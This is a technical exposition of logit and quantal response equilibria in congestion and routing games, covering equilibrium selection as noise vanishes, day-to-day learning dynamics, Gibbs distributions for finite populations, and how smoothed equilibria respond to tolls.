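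The difference between the two conditions grows with the number of drivers. Suppose N drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each equals its number of users. If all of them shift towards A, each faces N − 1 others who have made A slower, so κ = N − 1. But this shift corrects itself. The self-reinforcing shifts are those in which some drivers move towards A and others move towards B by the same total amount, and for these λ = 1. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every ε above 1/2, whatever the number of drivers. Below 1/2 there are always other equilibria, because the even split is again a saddle point of expected potential minus ε times entropy.

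If the N drivers instead split one unit of traffic equally, and each road's cost equals its share of that traffic, every effect on cost shrinks by a factor of N. The threshold becomes 1/(2N), which is 0.25 for two drivers and 0.005 for a hundred. It goes to zero as N grows, consistent with the nonatomic game, where the logit equilibrium is unique.

### Which Nash equilibria are limits

Every zero-noise limit of logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not such limits. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two options, and each prefers the less crowded one. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, determine exactly which Nash equilibria of this game are limits when there are three players.

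Suppose three drivers each choose between roads A and B, and the travel time on a road equals the number of drivers on it. If one driver takes A and another takes B, the third has a travel time of 2 on either road, so any probability of taking A is a best response for him. The other two cannot gain by switching either. There are six ways to put one driver on A and another on B, and each gives a line segment of Nash equilibria as the third driver's probability varies. The six segments join at their ends to form a ring. Its corners are the six pure equilibria, in which two drivers share a road and the third is alone on the other. The only Nash equilibrium outside the ring is the one in which all three drivers choose each road with probability 1/2.

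Kets and Voorneveld prove that the limits of logit equilibria are:

- the six pure equilibria;
- the midpoint of each of the six segments, where two drivers commit to different roads and the remaining driver tosses a fair coin;
- the equilibrium in which all three toss a coin.

Of a continuum of Nash equilibria, only thirteen are limits.

To see why other points on a segment are not limits, suppose the uncommitted driver takes A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Both committed drivers then strictly prefer their own roads, so under logit noise the probability that either takes the other road shrinks exponentially in 1/ε. The uncommitted driver's two roads differ in cost only because of these mistakes, so the difference vanishes much faster than ε and his logit choice probabilities approach 1/2.

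The midpoints are limits because they reduce to the two-driver game. If the uncommitted driver chooses each road with probability one half, he affects both roads equally, so the other two drivers face the same choice as in the two-driver game. At ε = 0.25, those two take A with probabilities of 97.9% and 2.1%, and the uncommitted driver takes it half the time.

At a pure equilibrium, each of the two drivers who share a road has a cost of 2 and would also have a cost of 2 on the other road. They are indifferent, yet in the limit both stay with certainty, because their mistakes die out slowly. Each of them still takes the other road 10.6% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 2% of the time at ε = 0.01. When one driver makes this mistake, the shared road becomes less congested, which gives the other a small reason to stay on it. The resulting difference in cost goes to zero more slowly than ε, so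 under the logit rule each driver's probability of choosing the shared road approaches one.

In this game too, the principal branch leads to the equilibrium with the highest expected total cost. The three drivers' expected total cost is 6 when they all toss coins and 5 at every equilibrium on the ring.

### Objections to the selection

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that with unrestricted random errors, quantal response equilibrium can account for any behaviour in any game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, illustrate this with an example, restated here in terms of costs. One road has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 2. A driver perceives the first road's cost correctly, but with probability r underestimates the second road's cost by 2 and so takes it. Otherwise,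 the driver overestimates the second road's cost by just enough to make the average error zero. Since r can be any probability below one, the errors can produce almost any choice frequency.

The usual reply is to restrict the errors. Goeree and colleagues point out that independent errors with a common distribution rule out such examples and make the theory testable. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, instead restrict the response rule. It must be smooth, give every option a positive probability, give lower-cost options higher probabilities, and raise an option's probability when its cost falls.

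As the errors shrink to zero, players approach best responses whatever the shape of the errors, and the limits are Nash equilibria. The error model may still affect which Nash equilibrium the path reaches, but it does not for two identical players who do best by choosing alike. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* proves that in these games the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium under any response rule with a monotonicity property. The risk-dominant equilibrium here is the one in which both players choose the option that is the better reply to a coin toss.

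When the players differ, both the error model and the units of cost can matter. In the two-driver example, if road A has an extra cost of 0.9 for driver 1 and 0.5 for driver 2, the two outcomes in which the drivers take different roads are still equilibria. A driver alone on A has a cost of 1.9 (driver 1) or 1.5 (driver 2), and joining the other driver on B would raise it to 2. The earlier comparison of m and n applies again, so the logit path ends with driver 1, who dislikes A more, on B and driver 2 on A.

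Multiplying all of driver 2's costs by four, as if we recorded them in a smaller unit, changes neither his best responses nor the Nash equilibria. But with the same ε for both drivers, he responds to cost gaps four times as sharply. As the noise falls, he commits to B before driver 1 does. At ε = 0.68 he takes B 95% of the time, which makes the two roads equally costly for driver 1. At lower noise driver 1 prefers A, and the path ends with driver 1 on A and driver 2 on B.

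Risk dominance does not depend on the units in this way. In a game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger product of the players' losses from switching alone. In the original units, the losses are 1.9 and 0.5 with driver 1 on B, a product of 0.95, and 0.1 and 1.5 with driver 1 on A, a product of 0.15. Multiplying driver 2's costs by four multiplies both products by four, so the equilibrium with driver 1 on B remains risk-dominant. In the new units, therefore, the logit path leads away from the risk-dominant equilibrium.

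Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, prove that this can happen. They also show that in their "logarithmic game", which replaces the entropy penalty with −Σ ln pᵢ, the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. In the drivers' game, the relevant payoffs are what each driver would lose by switching alone. With driver 2's costs multiplied by four, the sum is √1.9 + √2 ≈ 2.79 with driver 1 on B and √0.1 + √6 ≈ 2.77 with driver 1 on A. The logarithmic penalty therefore selects the equilibrium with driver 1 on B, while the entropy penalty selects the other in the same game and the same units. For two options, each penalty corresponds to some distribution of random errors, so the selected equilibrium can depend on which error distribution is assumed.

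Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call the logit form "somewhat arbitrary" and ask how far its equilibrium selection depends on that form. They allow every regular response rule that is the same for all players, depends only on cost differences and does not favour an option for its label. Under certain conditions on the payoffs of a game with two players, two options and two pure equilibria, all these rules select the same equilibrium. The drivers' game in its original units is a simple case. The comparison of m and n required only that both drivers respond to cost gaps by the same decreasing rule, which need not be logit. Friedman and Mauersberger defend the assumption of a common rule when people are assigned to the players' roles at random, because the average response is then the same in every role even if some people are noisier than others.

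This reply answers the objection about error models only if the players' costs are comparable. Multiplying everyone's costs by the same factor only rescales ε, and Bland and Turocy note that the path then passes through the same profiles. Scaling up only one player's costs is equivalent to giving that player a smaller ε. Minutes are a natural common unit in routing, but if driver 2's time is worth four times as much as driver 1's, the paths computed in minutes and in money can end at different equilibria. The modeller therefore has to decide in which unit the drivers are equally noisy.

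Friedman and Mauersberger also analyse rules that depend on payoff ratios instead of differences. Like the power rule, these don't depend on the units of payoff, but the choice probabilities they give can change when a constant is added to all of a player's payoffs.

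## How repeated choice reaches or misses these equilibria

If link costs rise with flow and drivers in a large population revise their routes a few at a time by the logit rule, traffic converges to the logit equilibrium at every positive noise level. If they all revise at once, the same rule can make traffic swing back and forth forever. Drivers who add up past costs, instead of looking only at current ones, can reach a Wardrop equilibrium even though their noise never shrinks. When there are only a few drivers, their choices keep changing at random, and the long-run outcome is a probability distribution over complete route profiles.

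### Gradual revision in a large population

Hofbauer and Sandholm assume that each driver reconsiders his route at random times, on average once per unit of time and independently of the others. In the two-route game from the introduction, let x be the share on route A and F(x) the logit response to the current costs. Drivers then leave A at rate x(1 − F(x)) and join it at rate (1 − x)F(x), so the share changes at the rate

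dx/dt = F(x) − x.

On a general network, each route's share p_r likewise moves toward its current logit response F_r. This process is the logit dynamic, and its rest points are exactly the logit equilibria.

To prove convergence, we look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the state stops moving. In a game with Beckmann's potential V, the objective of Fisk's program, V − εH, has this property. For one origin–destination pair with one unit of demand, its rate of change is

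Σ_r (c_r + ε ln p_r)(F_r − p_r).

The logit formula gives c_r = M − ε ln F_r, where M is the soft minimum. M is the same for every route, and the changes in the shares sum to zero, so M drops out and leaves

−ε Σ_r (ln F_r − ln p_r)(F_r − p_r).

The logarithm is increasing, so the two brackets have the same sign. The objective therefore falls unless every share equals its logit response. With several pairs, we weight each pair's sum by its demand and add the results.

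When no link cost falls as flow rises, the objective has a single minimizer, and traffic converges to it from any starting point. In the two-route game at ε = 0.1, the objective is 1 when everyone is on route B and falls to 0.769 at the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the same result for every error distribution that meets their smoothness conditions, with the penalty corresponding to that distribution in place of entropy. If some link costs fall as flow rises, the objective still decreases as traffic adjusts, but there may be several rest points, and the starting point can determine which one traffic approaches.

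They also cover stable games without a potential. There the Lyapunov function compares the population's current expected cost, minus ε times its entropy, with the lowest value it could reach at today's costs. For logit choice the difference is

ε Σ_r p_r ln(p_r/F_r),

which is zero only when p = F.

A real population is finite, so its path is random. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that in a congestion game with increasing costs, a large population almost certainly comes close to the logit equilibrium and stays close for a long time. Every driver has a positive probability of choosing any route at each revision, so the population eventually visits every possible division of traffic. But the fraction of time it spends away from the equilibrium goes to zero as the population grows.

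### Oscillation when everyone revises at once

Now suppose that all drivers revise every morning in response to yesterday's costs. The share on A then follows

x(t + 1) = F(x(t)).

Near the equilibrium share x*, the response has slope −b, where

b = 3x*(1 − x*)/ε.

Each day, a small deviation from equilibrium changes sign and its size is multiplied by b, so it shrinks only if b is less than 1. In this game, b reaches 1 when ε is about 0.73 and the equilibrium share is 41.6%. Below that noise level there is still a unique equilibrium, but any small disturbance grows until traffic alternates between two levels.

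| ε | Equilibrium share on A | b | Share on A if everyone revises daily | Largest share that can revise daily without instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 0.73 | settles at 42.9% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 41.4% | 1.04 | alternates between 26% and 58% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 1.44 | alternates between 4% and 85% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 35.3% | 6.9 | alternates between almost 0% and almost 100% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 33.6% | 67 | alternates between almost 0% and almost 100% | 2.9% |

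At ε = 0.1 the smoothed response is still steep, so drivers' choices keep oscillating, with swings almost as large as under exact best responses. Nearly every driver has a cost of about 2 each day, whereas the average cost at the logit equilibrium is 1.314.

The last column of the table comes from letting only a fraction α of the drivers revise each day:

x(t + 1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αF(x(t)).

Each step now multiplies a small deviation by 1 − α(1 + b), so the equilibrium is locally stable if α is less than 2/(1 + b). At low noise this bound is about 3ε. The logit dynamic corresponds to very small steps of this kind, so it converges however steep the response is.

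Slow learning has the same effect as infrequent revision. In day-to-day models dating back to Horowitz (1984), all drivers choose afresh every day, but they respond to a running average in which the latest cost has a weight between 0 and 1. In the two-route game, this weight has the same upper limit as α. Li, Wang and Nie review such models in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2024) and point out that the range of weights that guarantees stability shrinks to nothing as the noise vanishes. The zero-noise limit of the logit equilibria therefore does not predict where traffic goes when a population's habits of learning and revision are fixed, because the traffic starts to oscillate even as the equilibria approach Wardrop's.

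### Several groups of drivers

Gradual revision avoids these swings, but it does not always lead to a single outcome. Cianfanelli and colleagues simulated the logit dynamic on their network with three groups of drivers. When the noise level ε was above about 0.31, traffic converged to the same logit equilibrium from every starting point they tried. Below that level, this equilibrium became unstable and two stable ones appeared, one on each side (a pitchfork bifurcation). The two stable equilibria approach the strict Wardrop equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

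As the noise goes to zero, the unstable logit equilibrium converges to the third Wardrop equilibrium, in which every group splits between two routes. Drivers who revise their choices gradually would almost never end up there, so an outcome can be a limit of logit equilibria without being a plausible prediction.

Cianfanelli and Como prove part of this pattern for all games with large populations. They show that when the noise is low enough, there is a stable logit equilibrium near every strict equilibrium, because the response hardly varies with traffic there. They also show that when the noise is high enough, there is only one logit equilibrium, and traffic approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. On parallel roads, and on sets of parallel roads connected in series, the logit equilibrium is always unique and the dynamic converges to it at every noise level.

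### Choosing by accumulated costs

In all the processes so far, a positive ε keeps traffic away from the Wardrop equilibrium. Li, Wang and Nie propose a learning rule, cumulative logit, that removes this obstacle by replacing the average of past costs with their sum. Each route has a score S_r, to which drivers add the latest cost with a weight ω:

S_r(t) = S_r(t − 1) + ω c_r(t − 1).

They then choose by the logit rule, using the scores in place of the costs. The noise parameter stays fixed.

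In the two-route game, a third of the drivers choose A when its score exceeds B's by ε ln 2. At a logit equilibrium, today's costs must differ by that sort of amount every day. With accumulated scores, the difference can come from the past, and today's costs can be equal. Suppose that ε = ω = 1 and traffic starts evenly divided:

| Day | Share on A | Cost of A minus cost of B | Difference in scores after the day |
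|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 37.8% | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 34.7% | 0.041 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 33.8% | 0.013 | 0.687 |
| Limit | 33.3% | 0 | ln 2 = 0.693 |

Ordinary logit choice at the same noise level would put 42.9% of traffic on A and leave a permanent cost difference of 0.287 between the routes. The scores also explain why the split is uneven. At a Wardrop equilibrium, current costs give no driver a reason to prefer B, but here the drivers remember that A was slower.

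Routes that are too slow for a Wardrop equilibrium lose all their traffic. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three parallel roads with travel times x₁, x₂ + 1 and x₃ + 2.25 and a total demand of 3. At equilibrium, the travel time is 2 on the first two roads and 2.25 on the empty third road. At ω = 1, the third road's score therefore falls another 0.25 behind each day, without limit. With their ε = 4, its share eventually shrinks by about 6% a day.

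Li and colleagues prove convergence from any finite starting scores when link costs are smooth and never fall with flow. Links may also affect each other's costs, as long as these effects are not too asymmetric. The weights must satisfy one of two conditions:

- they go to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as 1/t does;
- they stay constant and below ε/(2L), where L is a Lipschitz constant for the route costs as functions of the choice probabilities.

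If the sum of the weights were finite, the scores would stay bounded, so every route would keep some traffic and the process could stop short of equilibrium. If the weights were constant but too large, traffic would overshoot. The second condition is stricter than necessary. In the two-route game L is 2, so at ε = 1 the condition requires a weight below 0.25, but the weight of 1 in the table also works. The equilibrium is locally stable for any weight below 3ε. The noise still limits how strongly drivers can react to each day's costs, but there is no longer any need to reduce it.

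The authors call this behaviour boundedly rational because drivers keep using routes with worse scores. But when ω = 1, drivers respond more and more sharply to differences in average cost. A score after t days is then t times the average daily cost, plus the starting score, so choosing by scores with noise ε is the same as choosing by average costs with noise ε/t.

The result also depends on perfect memory. If drivers forget a fraction δ of each score every day, any steady state has S_r = (ω/δ)c_r, and their choices there form an ordinary logit equilibrium with noise εδ/ω. If they forget 1% a day and ω = 1, the effective noise is 1% of ε. This is not zero, but the equilibrium may be close enough to Wardrop for many purposes. Averaging is the case δ = ω, where the effective noise is ε. The result also requires drivers to know each day's cost on the routes they did not take.

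### Where accumulated costs lead when route flows are not unique

When many route flows give the same Wardrop link flows, the starting probabilities determine which one cumulative logit reaches. Li and colleagues prove this in their study of the most likely route flow, for link costs that rise strictly with flow. Among all Wardrop route flows, the limit is the one closest to the starting choices in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one origin–destination pair is

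Σ_r p_r ln(p_r/p_r(0)).

The weights and the noise affect the path but not the destination.

The four-route network from earlier, in which drivers take A or B and then C or D, shows why. Each day's update multiplies a route's probability by exp(−ωc_r/ε) and then rescales all the probabilities. The cost of AC plus the cost of BD equals the cost of AD plus the cost of BC, because both sums contain each link once. The ratio

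p(AC) p(BD) / [p(AD) p(BC)]

therefore never changes. If all four routes start with equal probability, the ratio is 1, and the only Wardrop route flow with that ratio is (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3), the maximum-entropy one. Suppose instead that AC and BD start with 40% of the traffic each, and AD and BC with 10% each. The ratio is then 16, and traffic converges to about 29% on AC, 4% on AD, 21% on BC and 46% on BD. The link flows are the same as before, but 88% of the drivers who take A now continue on C.

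Equal starting probabilities always lead to the maximum-entropy route flow. Starting scores that are sums of link scores also lead to it, provided that all drivers use the same link scores. Drivers who first learn about the roads from one common map would meet this condition, but drivers loyal to particular whole routes generally would not. This explains how drivers' behaviour can select the maximum-entropy flow without their errors vanishing, as long as they start with no preferences among routes beyond those implied by shared link scores.

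Li and colleagues compared cumulative logit with four other adjustment processes in numerical experiments. Of those four, only the replicator dynamic came close to the maximum-entropy flow. The other three, including gradual exact best response, left some routes empty that the maximum-entropy flow uses. The cumulative update can be written as a multiplication that, for small weights, is nearly a step of the replicator equation, which helps explain why cumulative logit and the replicator dynamic behave similarly.

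### A few drivers revising one at a time

With few drivers, each revision changes the costs noticeably, and the process never settles. In the version Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, one randomly chosen player revises at each step, drawing a new route by the logit rule given the routes the others are currently using. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds only to the probabilities of the others' choices.

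The long-run distribution follows from Rosenthal's potential Φ. Let s and s′ be two profiles that differ only in driver i's route. From either profile, the probability of selecting driver i is the same, and so is the denominator of his logit formula, because both depend only on things that don't change between s and s′. The probabilities of moving in the two directions therefore have the ratio

P(s → s′)/P(s′ → s) = exp((Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s′))/ε) = exp((Φ(s) − Φ(s′))/ε).

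Now give each profile the probability

π(s) = exp(−Φ(s)/ε) / Σ exp(−Φ/ε),

where the sum runs over all profiles. With these probabilities, moves from s to s′ are exactly as frequent as moves from s′ to s, so the distribution does not change over time. This is the Gibbs distribution. Any profile can be reached from any other by changing one route at a time, so it is the only such distribution, and the process approaches it from every starting profile.

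The derivation requires all drivers to have the same ε. Qiao and Sun show for two travellers that, when noise levels differ, there may be no joint distribution of routes under which each traveller's choice, given the other's route, follows his own logit rule.

In the game with two drivers and two roads, Φ is 2 when they take different roads and 3 when they share one. There are two profiles of each kind, so the Gibbs probability that they take different roads is

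1/(1 + e^(−1/ε)).

On the principal branch of quantal response equilibria, the two drivers choose independently and take each road with equal probability at every noise level, so this probability is always one half. Each driver also uses each road half the time under the Gibbs distribution, but the drivers' choices are correlated.

| ε | Probability of different roads | Average cost per driver | Average number of revisions until the drivers exchange roads |
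|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.27 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.12 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.02 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 44,000 |

The average cost is 1.5 throughout the principal branch. Drivers in the Gibbs process have a lower average cost, even though they don't communicate, because each can see which road the other is using before revising his choice.

### How good the selected profiles are

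As ε goes to zero, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the profiles that minimize the potential and gives each of them the same probability. These profiles are Nash equilibria, but they need not minimize the players' costs.

Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, compares selection rules in a load-balancing game. Jobs of various sizes each choose one of m identical machines, as vehicles of different sizes might choose among parallel roads, and Penna judges outcomes by the load on the busiest machine. In a Nash equilibrium, this load can be up to 2(1 − 1/(m + 1)) times the lowest possible, a ratio that approaches 2 as m grows. For potential minimizers, Penna cites Asadpour and Saberi's result that the worst ratio is between 19/18 and 3/2. Selecting potential minimizers thus rules out the worst equilibria but does not guarantee the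 best outcome.

This advantage depends on players revising one at a time. If every subset of players has some chance of revising together, the worst ratio rises to m, which is worse than for any Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose three drivers use two equal roads, with two drivers on A and one on B. Either driver on A could switch to B without increasing his delay, given where the others are now. If both switch at once, all three are on B. They may then all move to A together, since each sees that it is empty. Each move is a best response to the others' current choices, so these moves do not become rare as the noise vanishes. All three drivers therefore share a road for a positive fraction of the time even in the zero-noise limit, whereas under one-at-a-time revision that fraction goes to zero.

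### How long the process takes

The last column of the two-driver table shows how rarely the drivers exchange roads when noise is low. To exchange roads, they must first share one, which requires a mistake. At ε = 0.1 a driver makes that mistake about once in 22,000 revisions, and half the time the drivers then return to their old roads. If each driver revises once a day on average, they exchange roads about once in 60 years. Over any shorter period, an observer would conclude that each driver had a fixed road, although the Gibbs distribution gives both arrangements equal probability.

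Kleer (2021), in *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games*, uses a game of this kind to show how slow convergence can be. If sharing a route costs φ more, the number of steps needed to come near the Gibbs distribution grows at least in proportion to exp(φ/ε). He then adds a move in which two randomly chosen players exchange routes, which lets the two drivers pass directly from one good arrangement to the other.

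With these exchanges, Kleer proves fast convergence for a class of networks called extension-parallel, which we can build from single links by joining networks side by side or adding one link at an end. For n players and R routes, the process comes within a distance δ of the Gibbs distribution in at most about

n³ [ln n + ln ln R + ln(2Φ_max/(εδ²))]

steps, where Φ_max is the highest value of the potential and δ is the largest error in the probability of any event. Lowering the noise now adds only a logarithmic term. The smallest network outside this class has two pairs of parallel links in series, which is the layout of the four-route example. Kleer's proof does not extend to it, because the potential lacks the convexity property that the proof uses.

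Link flows can converge quickly even when complete profiles converge slowly. In the two-driver game, each road carries one driver before and after the drivers swap roads, so a traffic counter would not detect the swap. Qiao and Sun ran one-at-a-time revision on the Sioux Falls network with 360,600 travellers and an ε of 3.3 minutes. After each traveller had revised once, the link flows were almost uncorrelated with those of the previous round. Low noise is a more serious obstacle when the likely profiles have different link flows and the process must pass through high-cost profiles to move between them.

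### Many drivers or little noise first

Martin Hazelton introduced the Gibbs approach to traffic assignment in 1998 under the name conditional stochastic user equilibrium. Each traveller in a finite population chooses by the logit rule, conditional on everyone else's actual routes. In his version, travellers evaluate a route without counting the delay they would add themselves. Qiao and Sun show that the Gibbs formula still holds if the potential for a link with k users is c(0) + … + c(k − 1) instead of Rosenthal's c(1) + … + c(k). The difference disappears when each traveller has a negligible effect on congestion.

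To see how the distribution behaves in a large population, divide the traffic in the two-route game among N equal drivers. The probability that k of them are on A is proportional to

[N!/(k!(N − k)!)] exp(−Φ(k)/ε).

The first factor counts the ways to choose which drivers take A. With x = k/N, its logarithm is approximately N·H(x), and Φ(k) is approximately N·V(x). The whole expression is therefore about

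exp(−N[V(x) − εH(x)]/ε).

As N grows with ε fixed, nearly all the probability concentrates near the minimizer of V − εH. This minimizer is the logit equilibrium, so Fisk's program describes the most likely traffic when many drivers revise their routes separately. Sending ε to zero afterwards gives the Wardrop equilibrium. Qiao and Sun prove both steps for general networks whose link costs are continuous and never decrease as flow increases.

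If ε goes to zero first, with N fixed, the entropy term does not help to decide the division of traffic, except by breaking exact ties. Only minimizers of the discrete potential remain. The average share on A in the two-route game depends on both limits, as calculated here with Rosenthal's potential:

| Number of drivers | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.0% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 43.4% | 36.8% | 36.4% |
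| N → ∞ | 42.9% | 35.3% | 33.3% |

With five drivers, exactly two take A as the noise vanishes. Reducing the noise further cannot bring the share to a third, because five drivers cannot divide in that proportion. With ten drivers, the potential is the same whether three or four take A. The average share is 36.4%, closer to 40% than to 30%, because there are more ways to choose four drivers than three.

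Taking both limits gives one third in either order. More generally, both orders give the same link flows when link costs rise strictly with flow, because the discrete potential divided by N converges to Beckmann's. For a given population, the right approximation depends on how ε compares with 3/N, the amount by which one driver's switch changes the cost difference between A and B. The logit equilibrium is a good approximation if ε is much larger than 3/N, and the discrete minimizers are if it is much smaller. A single car changes the travel time on a city road by far less than any plausible ε, so the logit equilibrium suits traffic models, while the discrete minimizers may suit three haulage firms.

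In games with several stable states, the order in which the population grows large and the noise vanishes can affect how long the population stays near each state and which one it favours in the long run. In *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2018) analyse large populations at a fixed noise level. They cite Binmore and Samuelson's argument that this limit suits most economic applications better than vanishing noise in a fixed population. They leave open how far the two orders of limits agree in general.

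### Fluctuations around the equilibrium

For a large but finite population, the Gibbs distribution also describes how much traffic varies around the logit equilibrium. A common shortcut is to fix the route costs at their equilibrium values and let every traveller choose independently. In the two-route game, the share on A would then have a variance of x(1 − x)/N. Under the Gibbs distribution it is approximately

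[x(1 − x)/N] / (1 + b),

where b is again the steepness of the response at equilibrium. When too many drivers happen to be on A, its cost rises and the next drivers to revise tend to avoid it. The steep response that causes oscillation when everyone revises at once therefore reduces fluctuations when drivers revise one at a time. With ten drivers at ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the share is 5.5 percentage points, against 15 under independent choice.

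Qiao and Sun measured this effect on larger networks. For a network with five links and 60 travellers, they calculated the exact distribution by listing all 18,081 possible combinations of route counts. Independent choice gave mean link flows within 0.6% of the exact values, but it overstated the flows' standard deviations by up to 48% and distorted the correlations between links by up to 0.155. The ordinary logit equilibrium was within 0.1% of the exact means, so the finite population affects the variation in traffic here but hardly changes the average.

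One study used a network with 19 links and 2,000 travellers to compare one-at-a-time revision with a variant that updates all travellers from one origin together at fixed costs. The variant overstated the standard deviation on every link, by between 12% and 65%. In Sioux Falls, the sum of the variances over all links was 28% of its value under independent choice. These differences matter when a count on one road is used to estimate the flow on another, because the estimate depends on variances and correlations.

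The absolute fluctuations are small when every traveller decides alone. In Sioux Falls, where links carry between about 5,000 and 23,000 vehicles, the largest standard deviation is 54 vehicles. If travellers chose in groups of 100 who always took the same route, the largest standard deviation would be 534. The model also holds the number of trips fixed, so it leaves out day-to-day changes in who is on the road. Observed counts can therefore vary much more than the Gibbs distribution predicts, even if every driver follows the logit rule exactly.

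## Computing equilibria and setting tolls with a smoothed response

At any positive ε, the logit equilibrium generally varies smoothly with a toll, so a planner can differentiate it to find how quickly traffic changes as the toll changes. If link costs rise with flow, this rate stays bounded as ε goes to zero, even though drivers' choices become ever more sensitive to costs. That sensitivity still makes the equilibrium harder to compute, so a planner who uses ε only as a numerical device must balance accuracy against ease of computation.

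### How equilibrium traffic responds to a toll

Take a nonatomic game with one origin–destination pair and one unit of traffic, and let t be the list of tolls on the routes, in units of cost. The equilibrium shares x satisfy x = F(x, t, ε), where F is the logit response to the route costs including tolls. A toll changes the shares directly, and the new shares then change congestion, which changes the shares again. Let p be the equilibrium probabilities, S the matrix diag(p) − pp′, and C the matrix of derivatives of the route costs with respect to the shares. Differentiating both sides of the equilibrium condition gives

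dx/dt = −(1/ε)S − (1/ε)SC · dx/dt, or (εI + SC) · dx/dt = −S,

where I is the identity matrix. By the implicit function theorem, the equilibrium is a differentiable function of the tolls if link costs are continuously differentiable and the matrix εI + SC is invertible. The same matrix determines the response to noise:

(εI + SC) · dx/dε = r, with rᵢ = pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)/ε.

Here cᵢ includes the toll, and c̄ is the average cost.

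If each link's cost depends only on its own flow and never falls as that flow rises, the matrix is always invertible. C is then symmetric, and v′Cv is never negative for any vector v. The same is true of S, because it is a covariance matrix. Suppose that (εI + SC)v = 0. Multiplying by v′C gives

ε v′Cv + (Cv)′S(Cv) = 0.

Neither term is negative, so both are zero. Hence Cv = 0, which leaves εv = 0, so v = 0.

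Bagchi and Boyles (2026), in *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium*, prove the corresponding result for networks with many origins and destinations. They also point out that changing one route's flow while holding the others fixed changes total demand. If the response is written to scale with total demand, the matrix to invert becomes singular, because the response always has the same total demand as the flows it was given. They avoid this by considering only changes that leave demand fixed.

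For parallel roads whose costs increase with traffic, *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) proves that raising a road's toll reduces its equilibrium traffic. More generally, if we multiply each road's change in toll by its change in traffic and add the results, the sum is negative unless every toll changes by the same amount, in which case the flows stay the same and the sum is zero. The paper omits this exception and states the result for any two lists of tolls.

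In the two-route game from the introduction, a toll t on route A changes the equilibrium condition to

3x − 1 + t = ε ln((1 − x)/x).

Differentiating gives

dx/dt = −p(1 − p)/(ε + 3p(1 − p)),

where p is the equilibrium share on A. With no toll to start with, the values are:

| ε | Share on A | Effect of a toll if congestion stayed fixed | Effect on the equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | −0.24 | −0.14 |
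| 0.1 | 35.3% | −2.3 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | 33.6% | −22 | −0.33 |
| Limit | 33.3% | unbounded | −1/3 |

If travel times stayed fixed, a small toll would push more drivers off A as ε shrinks. But each driver who leaves makes A faster and B slower, and this feedback strengthens at the same rate. The limit of −1/3 is the rate found for the Wardrop equilibrium in the introduction.

The bound depends on congestion. If two roads have the same constant cost, nothing offsets the toll, and the derivative at a tie is −1/(4ε). A charge on a combination of links can also have an unbounded effect. In the four-route network, suppose that only drivers who use both A and C pay a charge k. At the logit equilibrium,

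p(AC) p(BD) / [p(AD) p(BC)] = exp(−k/ε),

so even a tiny fixed charge empties route AC as ε goes to zero. The link flows hardly change, because drivers can swap combinations without changing the traffic on any link.

### Tolls that empty a road

Without noise, the share on A is (1 − t)/3 until the toll reaches 1, and zero for any higher toll. At t = 1 the slope jumps from −1/3 to 0, so the effect of a small toll change there depends on its direction. Noise rounds this kink:

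| Toll on A | Share at ε = 0.1 | Share at ε = 0.01 | Share without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 1.4% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | almost 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1, the slope is −0.28 at a toll of 0.5, −0.23 at 1 and −0.05 at 1.5. These nonzero slopes help an algorithm that adjusts tolls by following derivatives. Without noise, the derivative at a toll of 1.5 is zero, so an algorithm that starts there does not lower the toll. The noise must be large enough to avoid this problem. At ε = 0.01 and a toll of 1.5, the share on A is of the order of exp(−50), and the derivative is again practically zero.

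### Accuracy against steepness

With n routes, logit choice can raise a driver's expected cost by up to ε ln n, while the sensitivity of the choice probabilities grows in proportion to 1/ε. If a trip has a million possible routes and the planner accepts an excess of half a minute, the bound requires an ε of about 0.036 minutes. At that ε, a one-second delay on a route can divert up to 12% of the drivers.

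Smoothing can be worth the bias it introduces when it makes a problem solvable by standard methods. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) look for equilibria of large atomic games by minimizing a measure of how unequal each player's expected payoffs are across his options. The measure is zero at an equilibrium where players use all their options, but generally not at one where they avoid some. Adding an entropy bonus to the payoffs ensures that every equilibrium gives each option a positive probability, and the measure computed from these adjusted payoffs is zero exactly at the logit equilibria. It can also be estimated without bias from random samples of play.

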